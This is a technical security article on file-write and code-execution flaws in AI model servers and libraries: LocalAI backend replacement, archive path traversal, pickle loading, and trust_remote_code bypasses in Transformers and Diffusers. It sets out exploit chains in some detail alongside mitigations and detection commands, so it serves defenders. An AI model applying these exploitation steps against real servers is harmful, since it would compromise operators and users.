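Two more ways to bypass the filters appeared in June 2026. Ulbrych (2026), in *[CVE-2026-7774] tarfile.data_filter path traversal bypass allows writing outside the extraction directory*, reported that links with empty or folder-like names could redirect later files. CVE-2026-11940 followed nineteen days later, and OSV's *CVE-2026-11940* (2026) attributes it to an incomplete fix for CVE-2025-4330.

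CVE-2026-11940 shows why links are difficult to check. A link's target can be relative, such as "two folders up from here". That target is inside the destination if the link is three folders deep, but outside it if the link is only one folder deep. Python checked a symbolic link at its deep location and then, while handling a hard link to it, recreated it at a shallower one, where the same target could lead outside the destination. According to OSV, the fixed releases are 3.10.21, 3.11.16, 3.12.14, 3.13.15 and 3.14.7, along with a test release of 3.15.

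All the bypasses that reached outside the destination depended on links, which is strong evidence for refusing all links when an archive should hold only weights and settings. The filters remain useful for archives that need links, and they give developers shared code that others examine and repair. Even with a filter, extraction should run in an empty staging folder, under an account with few permissions.

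### Why the flaw keeps returning

The `get_file` function in Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, downloads a file and can unpack it. Keras used its own check on archives instead of Python's `data` filter. GitLab's *CVE-2025-12060* (2025) explains that a bug in following links along very long paths let crafted archives get past this check. Upgrading Python alone did not fix the problem, because Keras did not turn on the repaired filter. Users also had to upgrade to Keras 3.12, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-12060* (2025).

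Red Hat's *Bug 2487912 (CVE-2026-11816)* (2026) reports another fault in Keras's own check. Before version 3.14.0, Keras tested whether a file lay inside the folder the program was running from, instead of the folder it was unpacking into. In containers, the program often runs from `/`, the top of the disk. Every path is inside `/`, so the check then accepted every path.

A month later, NVD's *CVE-2026-12482 Detail* (2026) described a flaw in Keras 3.12.0, the version that had fixed the 2025 problem. Keras did not apply the same containment test to symbolic links as to ordinary files. The flaw matters most on Python 3.10 and 3.11, where Keras relied only on its own check. Python's developers had added the filters to older versions too, so Keras may have checked Python's version number instead of whether the filter was available. The fixed versions are less certain, because OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12482*,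 a page that collects vulnerability data, lists 3.12.3 and 3.15.0, but NVD's description includes neither.

Other projects did not check paths at all. One was MLflow, a platform for managing and packaging models, which called Python's extraction function directly. In March 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15031* (2026) reported that both parent-folder steps and absolute paths could put files outside the intended folder. The same month, GitLab's *CVE-2025-15036* (2026) described an extraction function in MLflow before version 3.7.0 that also lacked a path check. Viktorin had proposed the filters three years earlier. Python 3.14's default should block such paths, but a library that supports older versions cannot rely on it.

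Wiz says such flaws are easy to find partly because AI software is new and companies adopt it before it has standard security features. This explains some of the cases, including Ollama's lack of authentication. It cannot explain them all, since Python's tar library is decades old and its developers were still fixing it in 2026.

The risk starts with the tar format, which has to be able to restore a Unix machine from a backup, including its links, owners and permissions. Model publishers use the same format to send a few files to strangers, and the features needed for backups are dangerous in these downloads. The call that extracts a download can look identical to the one that extracts a backup, and Viktorin notes that it looks harmless to a colleague reviewing the code, so developers have to know about the danger already to think of looking for it.

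The old behaviour remains in use for compatibility. Python changed its default only in version 3.14, and many installations will stay on earlier versions for years. Python Enhancement Proposals require tools to unpack source packages safely, but they let a tool that normally uses the `data` filter warn the user and ignore the rule on older Python versions that lack the filter.

Model servers also build file paths from outside text in an unusual number of places. Archive entries are the obvious source, but Probllama used a digest and LocalAI's deletion flaw used a model's name, so a search for calls to archive functions would have found neither. Developers are more likely to prevent these flaws if all file operations go through one small piece of code that takes a folder and an untrusted name, and refuses any path outside the folder. Tests for that code should include links, neighbouring folders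 with similar names, and a program running from `/`.

The consequences depend on what else the server's account can write to. The Probllama attack replaced system files in Docker, which would not be possible from an account limited to the model folder. Many servers also keep their own programs in folders they can write to. In LocalAI 2.17.1, an archive listed in a model's configuration could overwrite those programs, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-6868* (2024).

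## How can a server's backend programs be replaced?

An attacker can replace a backend by overwriting the program installed on the server's disk or by supplying a different program for the server to download. LocalAI has been vulnerable to both attacks. The archive flaw in version 2.17.1 allowed overwriting, and until May 2026 LocalAI did not check that a downloaded backend was the one its developers had built.

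### From a file write to running code

An attacker who can write files to a machine still needs the machine to execute one of them. On many machines, an ordinary network service cannot change system programs or start-up scripts because they belong to an administrator account. A model server is an easier target because it stores its backends as files and runs them whenever a model needs them.

When LocalAI receives a request for a model that isn't in memory, it finds the folder of the backend named in the model's configuration and executes the `run.sh` script there, whatever it contains at that moment. If an attacker has replaced the script, the attacker's version runs under the server's account and can read the models, the settings and users' requests. Because `run.sh` is plain text, the attacker doesn't have to compile a program for the server's processor.

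An attacker can use the server to replace its backends only if the server can write to the folder that holds them. A server that installs its own backends normally has this permission because installation requires it. LocalAI's containers keep models in `/models` and backends in `/backends`, so an operator can give the two folders different permissions. However, automatic installation works only if the server can write to both.

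An attacker can replace a backend only if the server's account also has permission to overwrite it. Ordinary file permissions do not protect the backends if the server runs as root inside a container. An account that can write only to the model folder cannot overwrite them. The account's privileges also limit what the replacement can do.

Finally, someone has to load a model that uses the replaced backend. A backend that is already running generally continues with the old code, so the change takes effect at the next start. An attacker who can query the server can trigger this by requesting a model that uses the backend and isn't loaded yet. Otherwise they have to wait for a restart or another user's request. The attacker's code may therefore run weeks after the installation that replaced the backend, when a different model is loaded.

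An operator can check the first two conditions without changing anything. On Linux, this command lists everything in the backend folder that the server's account can modify:

```sh
sudo -u localai find /backends -writable
```

The account name and folder depend on the installation. If the command finishes without errors and lists nothing, an attacker should not be able to use a file-writing flaw in the server to replace or add a backend in that folder.

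### CVE-2024-6868

LocalAI 2.17.1 met all the conditions. When a model configuration listed an archive among its extra files, LocalAI checked the archive's name but not the names and links inside it.

Protect AI's *Arbitrary File Write via Automatic Archive Extraction* (2024), which credits a researcher called ozelis, describes an archive containing a symbolic link to a folder outside the model folder. The configuration gives the archive a harmless name, so it passes the check. LocalAI creates the link as it unpacks the archive, then writes a later file from the archive through that link, overwriting part of a backend. The attacker's code runs when someone next uses a model that depends on that backend.

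The attacker did not need access to the server, because an administrator who installed a stranger's configuration could set off the same steps.

MITRE's *Arbitrary File Write in mudler/LocalAI* (2024), the official catalogue record, rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10. This score is for an attacker with an ordinary account on the server, and it counts serious damage to integrity and availability but no loss of confidentiality. OSV lists 9.8, which is for an attacker without an account and adds a serious loss of confidentiality. The higher score better fits a LocalAI server without authentication. Even where every caller needs a key, 8.1 seems low, because code running as the server can read its data as well as change it.

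The flaw's catalogue number was reserved on 17 July 2024. Protect AI gave its paying subscribers the details the next day and published them on 25 September. The public catalogue record followed on 29 October, so operators who relied on it learned of the flaw almost fifteen weeks after the reservation.

Sources disagree on whether LocalAI 2.18.0 is safe. MITRE and Protect AI name 2.18.1 as the first fixed version, while Checkmarx's *Improper Link Resolution Before File Access ('Link Following')* describes only versions before 2.18.0 as affected. LocalAI's release notes for 2.18.0 list five bug fixes, none of them about archives. This is weak evidence, since developers sometimes leave security fixes out of release notes, but it agrees with the official record, so operators should treat 2.18.0 as vulnerable.

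### What the fix changed

The official record links to a commit beginning `a181dd0`, and NVD's *CVE-2024-6868 Detail* labels the link as a patch. That label is worth checking because LocalAI's records for another flaw point to a commit that is probably wrong.

The cited commit, `a181dd0`, very probably contains the fix, although its title mentions only a reorganisation. In LocalAI's source code, the message attached to the unpacking function describes two changes, moving the gallery code into a folder called `core` and forbidding symbolic links in archives. The security company SentinelOne reproduces part of the commit on its page about the flaw, and the excerpt shows the same move of the gallery code. SentinelOne generated the page with AI, so its own account of the flaw is weak evidence.

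The repaired function reads the whole archive before writing anything and rejects it if it contains a symbolic link. Otherwise, it unpacks the files. Checking in advance works here because, without links, no entry can change where later files are written.

The function checks only for symbolic links and leaves hard links, absolute paths and parent-folder references (`../`) to archiver, the library that unpacks the archive. The Go programming language's vulnerability database lists a path traversal flaw in how archiver handles tar files, with no known fix (Go, 2024). Snyk (2025) describes another flaw, in which links in an archive let archiver's `Unarchive` function overwrite files outside the destination folder. The library's developers have since abandoned it for a replacement.

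LocalAI's code from February 2026 still called `Unarchive`. LocalAI's own check blocks the attack Snyk describes, as long as it detects every symbolic link the library would create. For protection against any other attack, LocalAI depended on a library that no longer receives fixes.

The same code let archives overwrite existing files and set the library to keep unpacking a tar archive after an error, so a failed installation could leave some of its files behind. The release notes for LocalAI 4.3.0 list a change that makes unpacking stop at the first error, which probably corrects the second setting.

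### Starting a different program

Attackers could also make older versions of LocalAI start a program of their choice without overwriting a backend. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5181*, LocalAI 2.14.0 used the `backend` field of a model configuration in the name of the process it started, so someone who controlled the configuration could put the path of another program there.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-6983* (2024) reports a related flaw in LocalAI 2.17.1, the version with the archive problem. An attacker could upload a program file and have the server execute it. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8.

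Making the backend folder read-only would not have stopped either attack, because both left the original backends intact. The server also has to restrict which programs a configuration can name. The simplest rule is to treat the `backend` field as a name to look up in a list of installed backends, and never as part of a path or command.

### How backends reach the server today

LocalAI's main program included its backends until July 2025, when version 3.2.0 moved them all into a separate gallery. From that version on, LocalAI downloaded the right backend when a user installed a model. This made the main program much smaller and let users update a backend without waiting for a new LocalAI release.

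The change also meant that servers fetched programs from a container registry while running. A gallery entry gives the address of an OCI image, often ending in a label called a tag, such as `latest`. The publisher can move a tag from one image to another, so the same address can return different programs on different days.

Before version 4.3.0, LocalAI ran whatever backend program the registry returned. Di Giacinto acknowledges in *LocalAI 4.3* that a compromised registry, or someone who could alter the traffic, could have sent a different program without anyone noticing. An encrypted connection does not help if the attacker controls the registry or the account that publishes the images. LocalAI had this weakness for about ten months after it moved to downloaded backends.

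Updates make this kind of attack more attractive. LocalAI reports an update when it finds a newer version of a backend or a different digest, so if an attacker replaced an image under the same tag, the replacement would probably appear as an ordinary update. If the operator has turned on automatic updates, the server can install it without further approval. LocalAI does not keep earlier versions of backends, so the operator cannot simply switch back.

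### How LocalAI checks a backend's signature

The LocalAI project has signed its backend images since version 4.3.0, and LocalAI can check the signatures before installing an image. The project signs them with Sigstore, which Kyverno's *Sigstore* describes as a Linux Foundation project for signing software and recording signatures in a public log. Cosign, one of Sigstore's tools, handles container images.

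Traditional signing requires a private key that the publisher must keep secret for years, and anyone who steals the key can sign malicious files with it. LocalAI uses keyless signing, which replaces the long-lived key with a certificate for the automated job that built the image. The process runs as follows:

1. GitHub, where the project builds its images, issues a token that identifies the job: the repository, the workflow file that defines the job, and the branch or tag it runs from.
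2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate in the job's name.
3. The job signs the image, and a public log called Rekor records the signature.
4. The job stores the signature in the registry alongside the image.
5. Before installing the image, LocalAI checks its signature against a policy that names the expected signer.
6. LocalAI downloads exactly the image whose signature it checked.

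GitLab's *Sign artifacts and container images with self-hosted Sigstore* describes the same use of job tokens on GitLab's own build service. The fifth step combines four tests. The small project tako, which uses the same system, lists them in its *Sigstore tool-catalogue verification* documentation: the signature must match the certificate, the certificate must lead back to an authority the verifier trusts, the identity in the certificate must satisfy the policy, and the log must contain the signature.

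LocalAI publishes a backend as a list of images for different kinds of processor, and the build job signs both the list and each image in it. A server that downloads only the image for its own processor can still check that image's signature.

#### The identity policy

Anyone with a suitable account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, so the operator or gallery names the expected signer in a `verification` policy, which looks roughly like this:

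```yaml
verification:
  issuer: <GitHub's token service>
  identity_regex: <pattern for the accepted workflow and branch>
  source_repository: <repository the image must come from>
  not_before: <earliest accepted signing time>
```

The example pattern published with version 4.3.0 accepted the project's `backend_merge.yml` workflow on any branch, so anyone who could create a branch in the repository and run an altered copy of the workflow there could produce a matching signature. The pattern in the latest documentation accepts the workflow only on the main branch or a release tag. The documentation also advises operators who use only one of these to narrow the pattern further.

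The optional `source_repository` field is for workflows shared by several repositories. These repositories can all sign their images with the same workflow, and the identity in the certificate names the workflow rather than the repository. A policy that checks only the identity would therefore accept an image signed for any of them. LocalAI compares the repository address exactly, so a different letter case or a trailing slash causes a mismatch.

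Older versions of LocalAI ignore this field without reporting an error. An organisation that runs LocalAI on several machines has to upgrade every copy before it can rely on the restriction.

#### Pinning the digest

After LocalAI verifies an image's signature, it downloads the image by the verified digest, which a substituted image would not match. This closes a check-to-use gap. If LocalAI requested the tag `latest` for both the check and the download, a malicious registry could return the genuine image for the check and another one for the download.

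Kyverno, which enforces rules on software running in container clusters, takes a similar precaution. When it verifies an image's signature, it adds the digest to the image's address by default, so that the cluster runs the image that was verified.

#### Revoking signatures by date

LocalAI rejects every signature logged before the policy's `not_before` date. If an attacker takes over the signing workflow, the maintainers can invalidate the attacker's signatures by repairing the workflow, signing the trustworthy images again and moving the date forward. Revoking the certificates would achieve little, because they expire shortly after signing.

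The method is simple, but it also rejects every genuine image from before the new date, so installations under the new policy may fail until the maintainers have signed replacements. It works only on servers that receive the new date, and it does not remove malicious backends already installed.

Who can change the date depends on where the policy is stored. Di Giacinto describes a policy in the gallery file, which lets the maintainers update the date for everyone at once. But an attacker who controls that file could also change the accepted signer or delete the policy. In the latest documentation, the policy is in the server's own gallery setting, where changes to the gallery file can't affect it. Each operator must then learn of an attack and change the date on every server. The local setting is safer for programs that the server will execute, provided that someone is responsible for updating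 it.

The signature covers the image but not the gallery entry that points to it, so even with a local policy, an attacker who controls the gallery could direct servers to an old image that the project signed before discovering a flaw in it. A recent `not_before` date limits how old that image can be.

### Limits of the signature check

LocalAI's backend integrity check does little by default. If a gallery has no policy, LocalAI logs a warning and installs the backend anyway. Operators can set `LOCALAI_REQUIRE_BACKEND_INTEGRITY` to turn on a strict mode, which refuses galleries without a policy, images without a suitable signature, and signatures from the wrong identity.

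When the feature appeared, the default gallery had no policy yet, and Di Giacinto described the new system as working but not enforcing much. He advised operators to wait until their gallery had a policy before turning on strict mode, because otherwise LocalAI would refuse to install backends from it. The instructions in the latest documentation are still to add a policy before enabling strict mode.

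Leaving strict mode off was reasonable in the first release, when few images had signatures, but it is harder to justify as a permanent default. The warning appears during an installation that may have started automatically, and the backend then works normally, so an operator has little reason to read the log. Most people who install LocalAI and never change this setting will probably go without the protection.

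Adding a policy without strict mode may not be enough either. Di Giacinto says strict mode turns two warnings into failures, one for a missing policy and one for a missing digest. According to the documentation, strict mode also rejects unsigned images and mismatched identities. Operators who want LocalAI to reject these should turn on strict mode and test it, for example by trying to install an unsigned image on an isolated machine.

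The test should include images that an administrator installs directly. LocalAI's web interface can install a backend from an image address, a web address or a local path, without using a gallery. A policy attached to a gallery may not apply to these installations.

#### Two ways to install the same backend

LocalAI now keeps its official list of backends in a file called the backend library, and a script generates the older gallery from it. The library records the digest of most release images. When an operator installs a backend from the Add-ons page, LocalAI installs by digest, applies the library's signature check and limits the download to 8 GiB by default. The Backends page can read the same library, but it installs by tag, as it did from the gallery.

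Even if a maintainer has recorded the right digest, the server may still install whatever image the tag points to. A signature policy would detect an image from outside the project, but not an older or newer image from the project itself. The library has no digests for development images or for new images that the maintainers listed before publishing them.

#### Changes after installation

LocalAI's documentation describes checking a backend's signature during installation, but not each time the backend starts. If LocalAI checks only at installation, signing doesn't protect a backend against flaws that let an attacker overwrite files, such as CVE-2024-6868. The attacker could wait until LocalAI has verified and installed the genuine image, then overwrite `run.sh` on the disk.

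Operators can detect such changes by recording the digests of all backend files after a trusted installation and comparing them later:

```sh
# once, after a trusted installation
find -L /backends -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2 > /root/backends.txt

# later; no output means that the files have not changed
find -L /backends -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2 | diff /root/backends.txt -
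```

Comparing the backend files with a saved list reveals new, missing and altered files. The server's account must not be able to write to that list, or an attacker could update it to match the changed files. The operator should expect some false alarms, because legitimate upgrades change files and Python backends may create compiled copies of their own.

### Which copy of a backend runs

An operator can also install backends through the operating system's package manager, which puts them in a system folder, `/var/lib/local-ai/backends` by default. The package manager normally runs as an administrator, so LocalAI needs only read access to the folder. An attacker who exploits a flaw in LocalAI then cannot overwrite these backends directly.

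However, backends in the folder that LocalAI manages itself, which the documentation calls user-managed, take priority over system backends with the same name. The same applies to backends that share an alias. For example, the package manager might have installed `cpu-audio-cpp` and `rocm-audio-cpp`, two builds of the `audio-cpp` backend for different hardware. Installing either build in the user-managed folder would hide both system copies, and a model that uses `audio-cpp` would run on the user-managed build.

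An attacker who can write to the user-managed folder can replace a system backend without overwriting any files. LocalAI treats a folder containing `run.sh` as a backend and, if there is no metadata file, names the backend after the folder. A new folder with the same name as the system backend is enough to take its place, even if the system copy is well protected. Unpacking code that refuses to overwrite existing files would not prevent this.

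The rule exists because the project releases the builds in a family together, and mixing a new build with an old system package could cause errors that are hard to explain. LocalAI also prevents an alias in a system package from taking over the name of a backend the user installed, so a package update cannot unexpectedly change which backend runs the user's models.

These are sensible precautions against accidents, but they give priority to the folder that is easier to attack. An operator who relies on system packages for security should also make the user-managed folder read-only for the server.

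When `LOCALAI_PREFER_DEV_BACKENDS` is on, LocalAI selects an installed build whose name ends in `-development` over a stable one, even if the stable build suits the hardware better. The setting is off by default, and production servers have little reason to turn it on.

### Turning off backend installation

Setting `LOCALAI_DISABLE_BACKEND_INSTALL=1` turns off backend installation, whichever part of the program requests it. This suits servers that always run the same backends.

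| Action | With backend installation turned off |
|---|---|
| Install a backend from a gallery, image, web address or local path | LocalAI refuses |
| Install the backends listed in a start-up setting | LocalAI refuses |
| Upgrade backends by hand or automatically | LocalAI refuses, and the automatic updater does not start |
| Install a model whose backend is missing | LocalAI refuses before downloading anything |
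| Install a model whose backend is present | LocalAI allows it |
| Run, list or delete installed backends | LocalAI allows it |

The refusal also applies to LocalAI's built-in assistant, which can otherwise install and upgrade backends when an administrator asks. LocalAI reads the setting only at startup, so someone who gains access to the web interface cannot turn installation back on from there.

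This setting protects a server with a stable set of models better than signature checking does, because a compromised registry cannot send a malicious backend to a server that never requests one. It does not protect the files already on the disk, and LocalAI would presumably still run a backend that an attacker had written there through another flaw. But a server that no longer installs backends does not need permission to write to their folders, so the operator can make both backend folders read-only. This removes the first condition for turning a file write into running code.

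When installation is off, LocalAI stops checking for new versions, so it will not report that a backend is out of date. The operator has to follow the project's releases, test new backends elsewhere and install them through the package manager or a new container image. Otherwise, the server may keep a vulnerable backend for years.

Operators can confirm the setting by requesting `/api/features`, where LocalAI reports `backend_install` as `false`. If LocalAI runs on several machines, each worker applies the setting only to its own backends, so a worker without it can still download new programs even if the main server has it.

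## Can a correctly stored model still run code when it is loaded?

A server with trusted, read-only backends and careful unpacking can still run a stranger's code when it loads a model. The backend has to interpret the model's files, some of which can contain code or specify where to fetch it. This code runs inside the genuine backend with all of its permissions, so the attacker doesn't need to put any file in the wrong folder.

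### How loading a model can run code

Many models, especially older ones, store their weights with pickle, Python's built-in way to save objects to a file. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the saved objects, and a step can call a Python function. Python cannot rebuild some objects without such a call, but whoever makes the file chooses the function. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, explain that an attacker can use this feature to run any code while a program reads the file. The code runs before anyone sends the model a request.

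PyTorch added a setting, `weights_only=True`, that should load the weights in such a file without running code. In April 2025, a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code even with the setting on. According to Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, NVD scored it 9.8 out of 10. Other formats also mix data and code. Keras models, for example, can contain Lambda layers, which hold Python functions that attackers can use to run code (CVE-2024-3660).

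A publisher can also put ordinary Python files next to the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which loads language models and many other kinds of model, can import files whose names begin with `modeling_`, and PyTorch Hub uses `hubconf.py`. Importing a Python file runs its code without isolating it from the rest of the program.

A loader also acts on the contents of configuration files and templates, even though they look like data. A configuration field can name a class to create or a repository to fetch something from. Reviewers can easily overlook a field that names a repository because the field itself contains no code. A chat template is a small program, with conditions and loops, that arranges a conversation into the text format a model expects. It is harmless only if its interpreter stops it from reaching anything beyond the conversation.

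### What `trust_remote_code` promises

Transformers and Diffusers (Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models) both have a setting called `trust_remote_code`. When it is off, as it is by default, they should load a model using only code that is already installed. If the repository needs its own Python files, loading stops with an error. In Diffusers, the error message links to the file for the user to read and explains how to allow it.

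The setting only controls whether the publisher's code can run. Once a user turns it on, that code can do whatever the user's own programs can do. The setting also does not govern pickle, which is a separate way to run code.

Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions of this setting and its PyTorch Hub equivalent on developer sites. Some users believed that turning it on only allowed the library to read a model's metadata, and others confused it with pinning a version. These misunderstandings make people more willing to turn it on. In 2026, researchers showed that keeping it off, as many security policies require, did not make a company safe from code in the repository with either library.

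### A configuration field that fetched code

Transformers reads a model's settings from `config.json`. Until version 5.3.0, it copied almost every field in that file into its internal settings, including fields that only the library was supposed to set. One of them, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others.

Hugging Face had also let users download faster versions of this code, called kernels, from its hub. If the field contained the name of a repository, Transformers downloaded that repository as a kernel and imported its Python code without checking `trust_remote_code`. A publisher could therefore name their own repository in the configuration and run its code on the machine of anyone who loaded the model. This flaw is CVE-2026-4372.

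The Transformers developers had recognized part of the danger. The library removed the internal field whenever it saved a configuration, and it overrode a similar public field when reading one. But it still accepted the internal field from a downloaded file, which left the attack possible.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security, whose researchers found the flaw, says it affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package. Pluto Security's range is more convincing because its researchers identified the code change in 4.56.0 that made the attack possible. GitLab's broader range may cause unnecessary alarms but should not miss a vulnerable server.

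The number of exposed machines is much less clear. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) repeats Pluto's estimate of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in about six months. Pluto also reports about 1.7 million downloads of the `kernels` package in that period, less than one per cent as many. Pluto argues that the package is common on the most valuable machines, which is plausible, but the smaller figure is the better guide to scale. Neither figure is a count of machines, since an automated build may download the same package every day and one container image may run on thousands of servers.

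Since version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, Transformers has ignored two internal fields, including this one, when it reads a configuration. It also now requires `trust_remote_code=True` before it loads a kernel from anywhere except Hugging Face's official kernel account. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted fields to a list of forbidden ones, because developers can add a dangerous field later and forget to forbid it. The kernel rule partly makes up for this, because loading a kernel from an unofficial account through such a field would still require the user's consent.

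The fix was released ten days after Pluto's report, but the public vulnerability record did not appear until 24 May, 81 days after the release. Until then, operators had only a line in the release notes that mentioned "a security vulnerability" among other kernel fixes. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly downloads. The code change was public, and anyone who read it could have worked out the flaw, though the delay may have kept details from some attackers.

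Operators can search the configurations they have already downloaded:

```sh
grep -Rl --include=config.json "_attn_implementation_internal" /models
```

The folder to search depends on the installation, and Hugging Face's cache needs the same search. Transformers leaves this field out of the files it saves, so any match deserves investigation. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because someone may have since deleted the model, and JSON allows the same name to be written in other ways that a plain text search would miss.

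Transformers 5.3.0 fixes the kernel flaw but leaves a less serious one. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's custom text-generation code to the local cache before checking for permission (CVE-2026-80047). Transformers did not run the code without consent, but a server upgraded only to 5.3.0 can still save unapproved Python code to its disk.

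### Diffusers and the check-to-use gap

Diffusers had a permission check, but it was too far from the code it was supposed to control. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe how the library loaded a model before version 0.38.0:

1. Diffusers fetched the configuration.
2. It checked whether the model called for custom code, and stopped if the user had not allowed any.
3. It fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request.
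4. It read the configuration again, this time from the disk, and worked out which Python file to load.
5. It imported that file.

Diffusers consulted `trust_remote_code` only in step 2. If step 4 led to a file that the check had not considered, Diffusers ran it anyway.

CVE-2026-45804 is a check-to-use gap in the strict sense. Unless the user pinned a version, each request returned the newest one. Someone who controlled the repository could change the configuration between the check and the second request, so that Diffusers checked a harmless version and loaded a malicious one. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds. They suggest that the owner of a popular repository could catch a few downloads by chance by repeatedly making and undoing the change.

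The attack takes fewer attempts against popular models. By a rough calculation, if a model has one new download per second, each change catches 0.3 downloads on average, so the attacker needs three or four attempts to reach one machine. With 100 new downloads a day, they need nearly 3,000. The attempts would also leave traces, because anyone who began a download before the attacker undid the change would see an unexpected error about custom code. Machines that already had all the files were safe from this attack. So were users who pinned a version, because both requests then returned the same files. The flaw scored 7.5, against 8.8 for the other Diffusers flaws, because the timing is difficult.

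Exploiting CVE-2026-44827 did not depend on timing. If a user did not request a custom pipeline (the code that coordinates a model's parts), that option had Python's empty value, `None`. The Diffusers loader turned this value into a file name and looked for `None.py` in the repository. The check for custom code handled the empty value differently and did not count that file as custom code, so a repository containing it passed the check and Diffusers ran the file. Pinning the repository to a specific version would not have helped if that version already contained the file.

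The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-44513, covers three cases. In one, a user loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, but Diffusers checked only the model's repository for custom code. In the other two, the user loaded the model from a local folder. Because Diffusers had nothing to download, it skipped the download function, which contained the check, and ran custom code from the folder or from a separate repository on the hub without requiring the user's permission. The local cases matter for model servers because a server that downloaded the files itself and then gave Diffusers the folder would have bypassed the check, even if it pinned the files to one commit.

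Zaban and Shani trace all these flaws to the split between two web requests. That explains CVE-2026-45804, but the local cases don't involve that split, and the `None.py` flaw can be exploited even if the repository never changes. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, gives a better general explanation for the cases it covers: the check was inside the download function instead of where Diffusers loads the code.

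Diffusers 0.38.0 fixes all three CVEs by moving the permission check into `get_cached_module_file`, which every custom Python file has to pass through, whether it comes from the hub, a local folder or a mirror. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May.

Here too, vulnerability records don't reliably show who is affected. GitLab has withdrawn its entry for *CVE-2026-44827* (2026) without giving a reason. The entry has the same title as the advisory for CVE-2026-44513, so GitLab may have treated it as a duplicate. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) gives the affected range as everything before 0.38.0, but its list of individual versions stops at 0.16.0. A scanner that reads only that list would miss later vulnerable versions.

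For people who cannot upgrade yet, the maintainers recommend looking for unexpected Python files before loading a model from a local folder:

```sh
find -L /models -type f -name "*.py"
```

Most models should have none. This check would not have found the Transformers kernel, which was in a different repository from the model.

#### After the user says yes

Zaban and Shani also found a weakness in Transformers that applies after the user has allowed custom code. In some cases, the library reads the configuration from one version of a repository but fetches the Python file from the newest version. A publisher can therefore show reviewers harmless code and later briefly replace it with malicious code. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new file, but runs the file without waiting for the user to respond.

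Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, but Zaban and Shani mention neither a CVE number nor a fix. Until there is a fix, users who review a repository's custom code should pin the exact version they read, because otherwise their permission to run it also covers any code the owner adds later.

### How many models need custom code?

The January 2026 study by Siddiq and colleagues is the broadest measurement of this risk so far. They collected repository listings from five platforms and looked for a tag that marks custom code or for files whose names suggest it. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories matched, or 1.74 per cent. The share was 3.20 per cent on OpenCSG and 4.65 per cent on ModelScope, two smaller hubs. They also counted all 16 repositories at OpenMMLab and all 26 at PyTorch Hub.

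These figures are a better measure of how many repositories contain custom code than of how many need it. The researchers counted any repository that had a file called `__init__.py`, and they included every OpenMMLab repository without checking for one. The total of about 46,000 probably also contains duplicates, since OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from other sites in 2024.

The researchers next traced which of the 128,487 Python files in these repositories could run during loading. They started from the files that a loader imports and followed the calls from there, which left 67,009 files. They examined these with four tools, none of which ran the code.

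| Tool | What it searches for | Hugging Face repositories flagged | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Risky habits in Python code | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements, 78% of findings |
| Semgrep | Risky code patterns | 1,691 (4.60%) | Loading NumPy or pickle data in PyTorch, 76% |
| CodeQL | Unsafe flows of data through a program | 1,894 (5.16%) | Possible timing attacks on secrets, 98% |
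| YARA | Signatures of known malware and file types | 2,562 (6.98%) | A 3D drawing format, 83% |

Few of these results are evidence of an attack. An `assert` statement stops a program when a condition is false and is common in ordinary research code. YARA's main match identifies a file format, and many of the others identify code or data that mentions virtual machines. Malware sometimes looks for virtual machines to avoid analysis, but Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge in their results that such matches do not confirm malicious behaviour. In their conclusion, however, they call these matches malicious code, which goes further than the data allow.

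Semgrep's results are more relevant. They include 1,557 uses of pickle with PyTorch and 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as code. So a model with safely stored weights may still come with a Python file that opens a pickle file. Bandit also found 3,803 unsafe downloads from Hugging Face in the custom code. An operator who pins such a model may still run code that downloads unpinned files.

The study traced calls without running the code, which misses files that a program chooses while it runs, so the researchers call their results a lower bound. But the tools also raise false alarms, so the number of repositories with real weaknesses could be lower than the study's count. Model scanners such as PickleScan found nothing in the Python files that could run during loading, but this is weak evidence of safety because these scanners mainly inspect stored weights.

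### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file consists of a header followed by the blocks of numbers it describes. The format cannot express a function call, so reading the file should not run any code from its author. This is a firmer guarantee than scanning a pickle file, which works only if the scanner recognises the dangerous calls. Siddiq and colleagues report that safetensors also loads at least as fast as pickle, so there is little reason to publish new weights as pickle.

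However, safetensors covers only the weights. A typical repository also contains a configuration, files for the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), often a chat template, and sometimes Python code. The Transformers kernel flaw worked through `config.json` and the Diffusers attacks worked through Python files, so storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented either. Accepting only safetensors weights prevents attacks through pickle files, but operators should still treat every other file as untrusted input.

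### Is custom code worth the risk?

Researchers have a good reason to publish code with their models. Early neural networks combined standard layers, so a configuration file could describe them completely. A new model may use a new form of attention or a new way of representing word order, and its weights are useless without code to apply them correctly. Without the publisher's code, users would have to write their own from the paper or wait for a library to add it. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025, came with its own Python configuration file.

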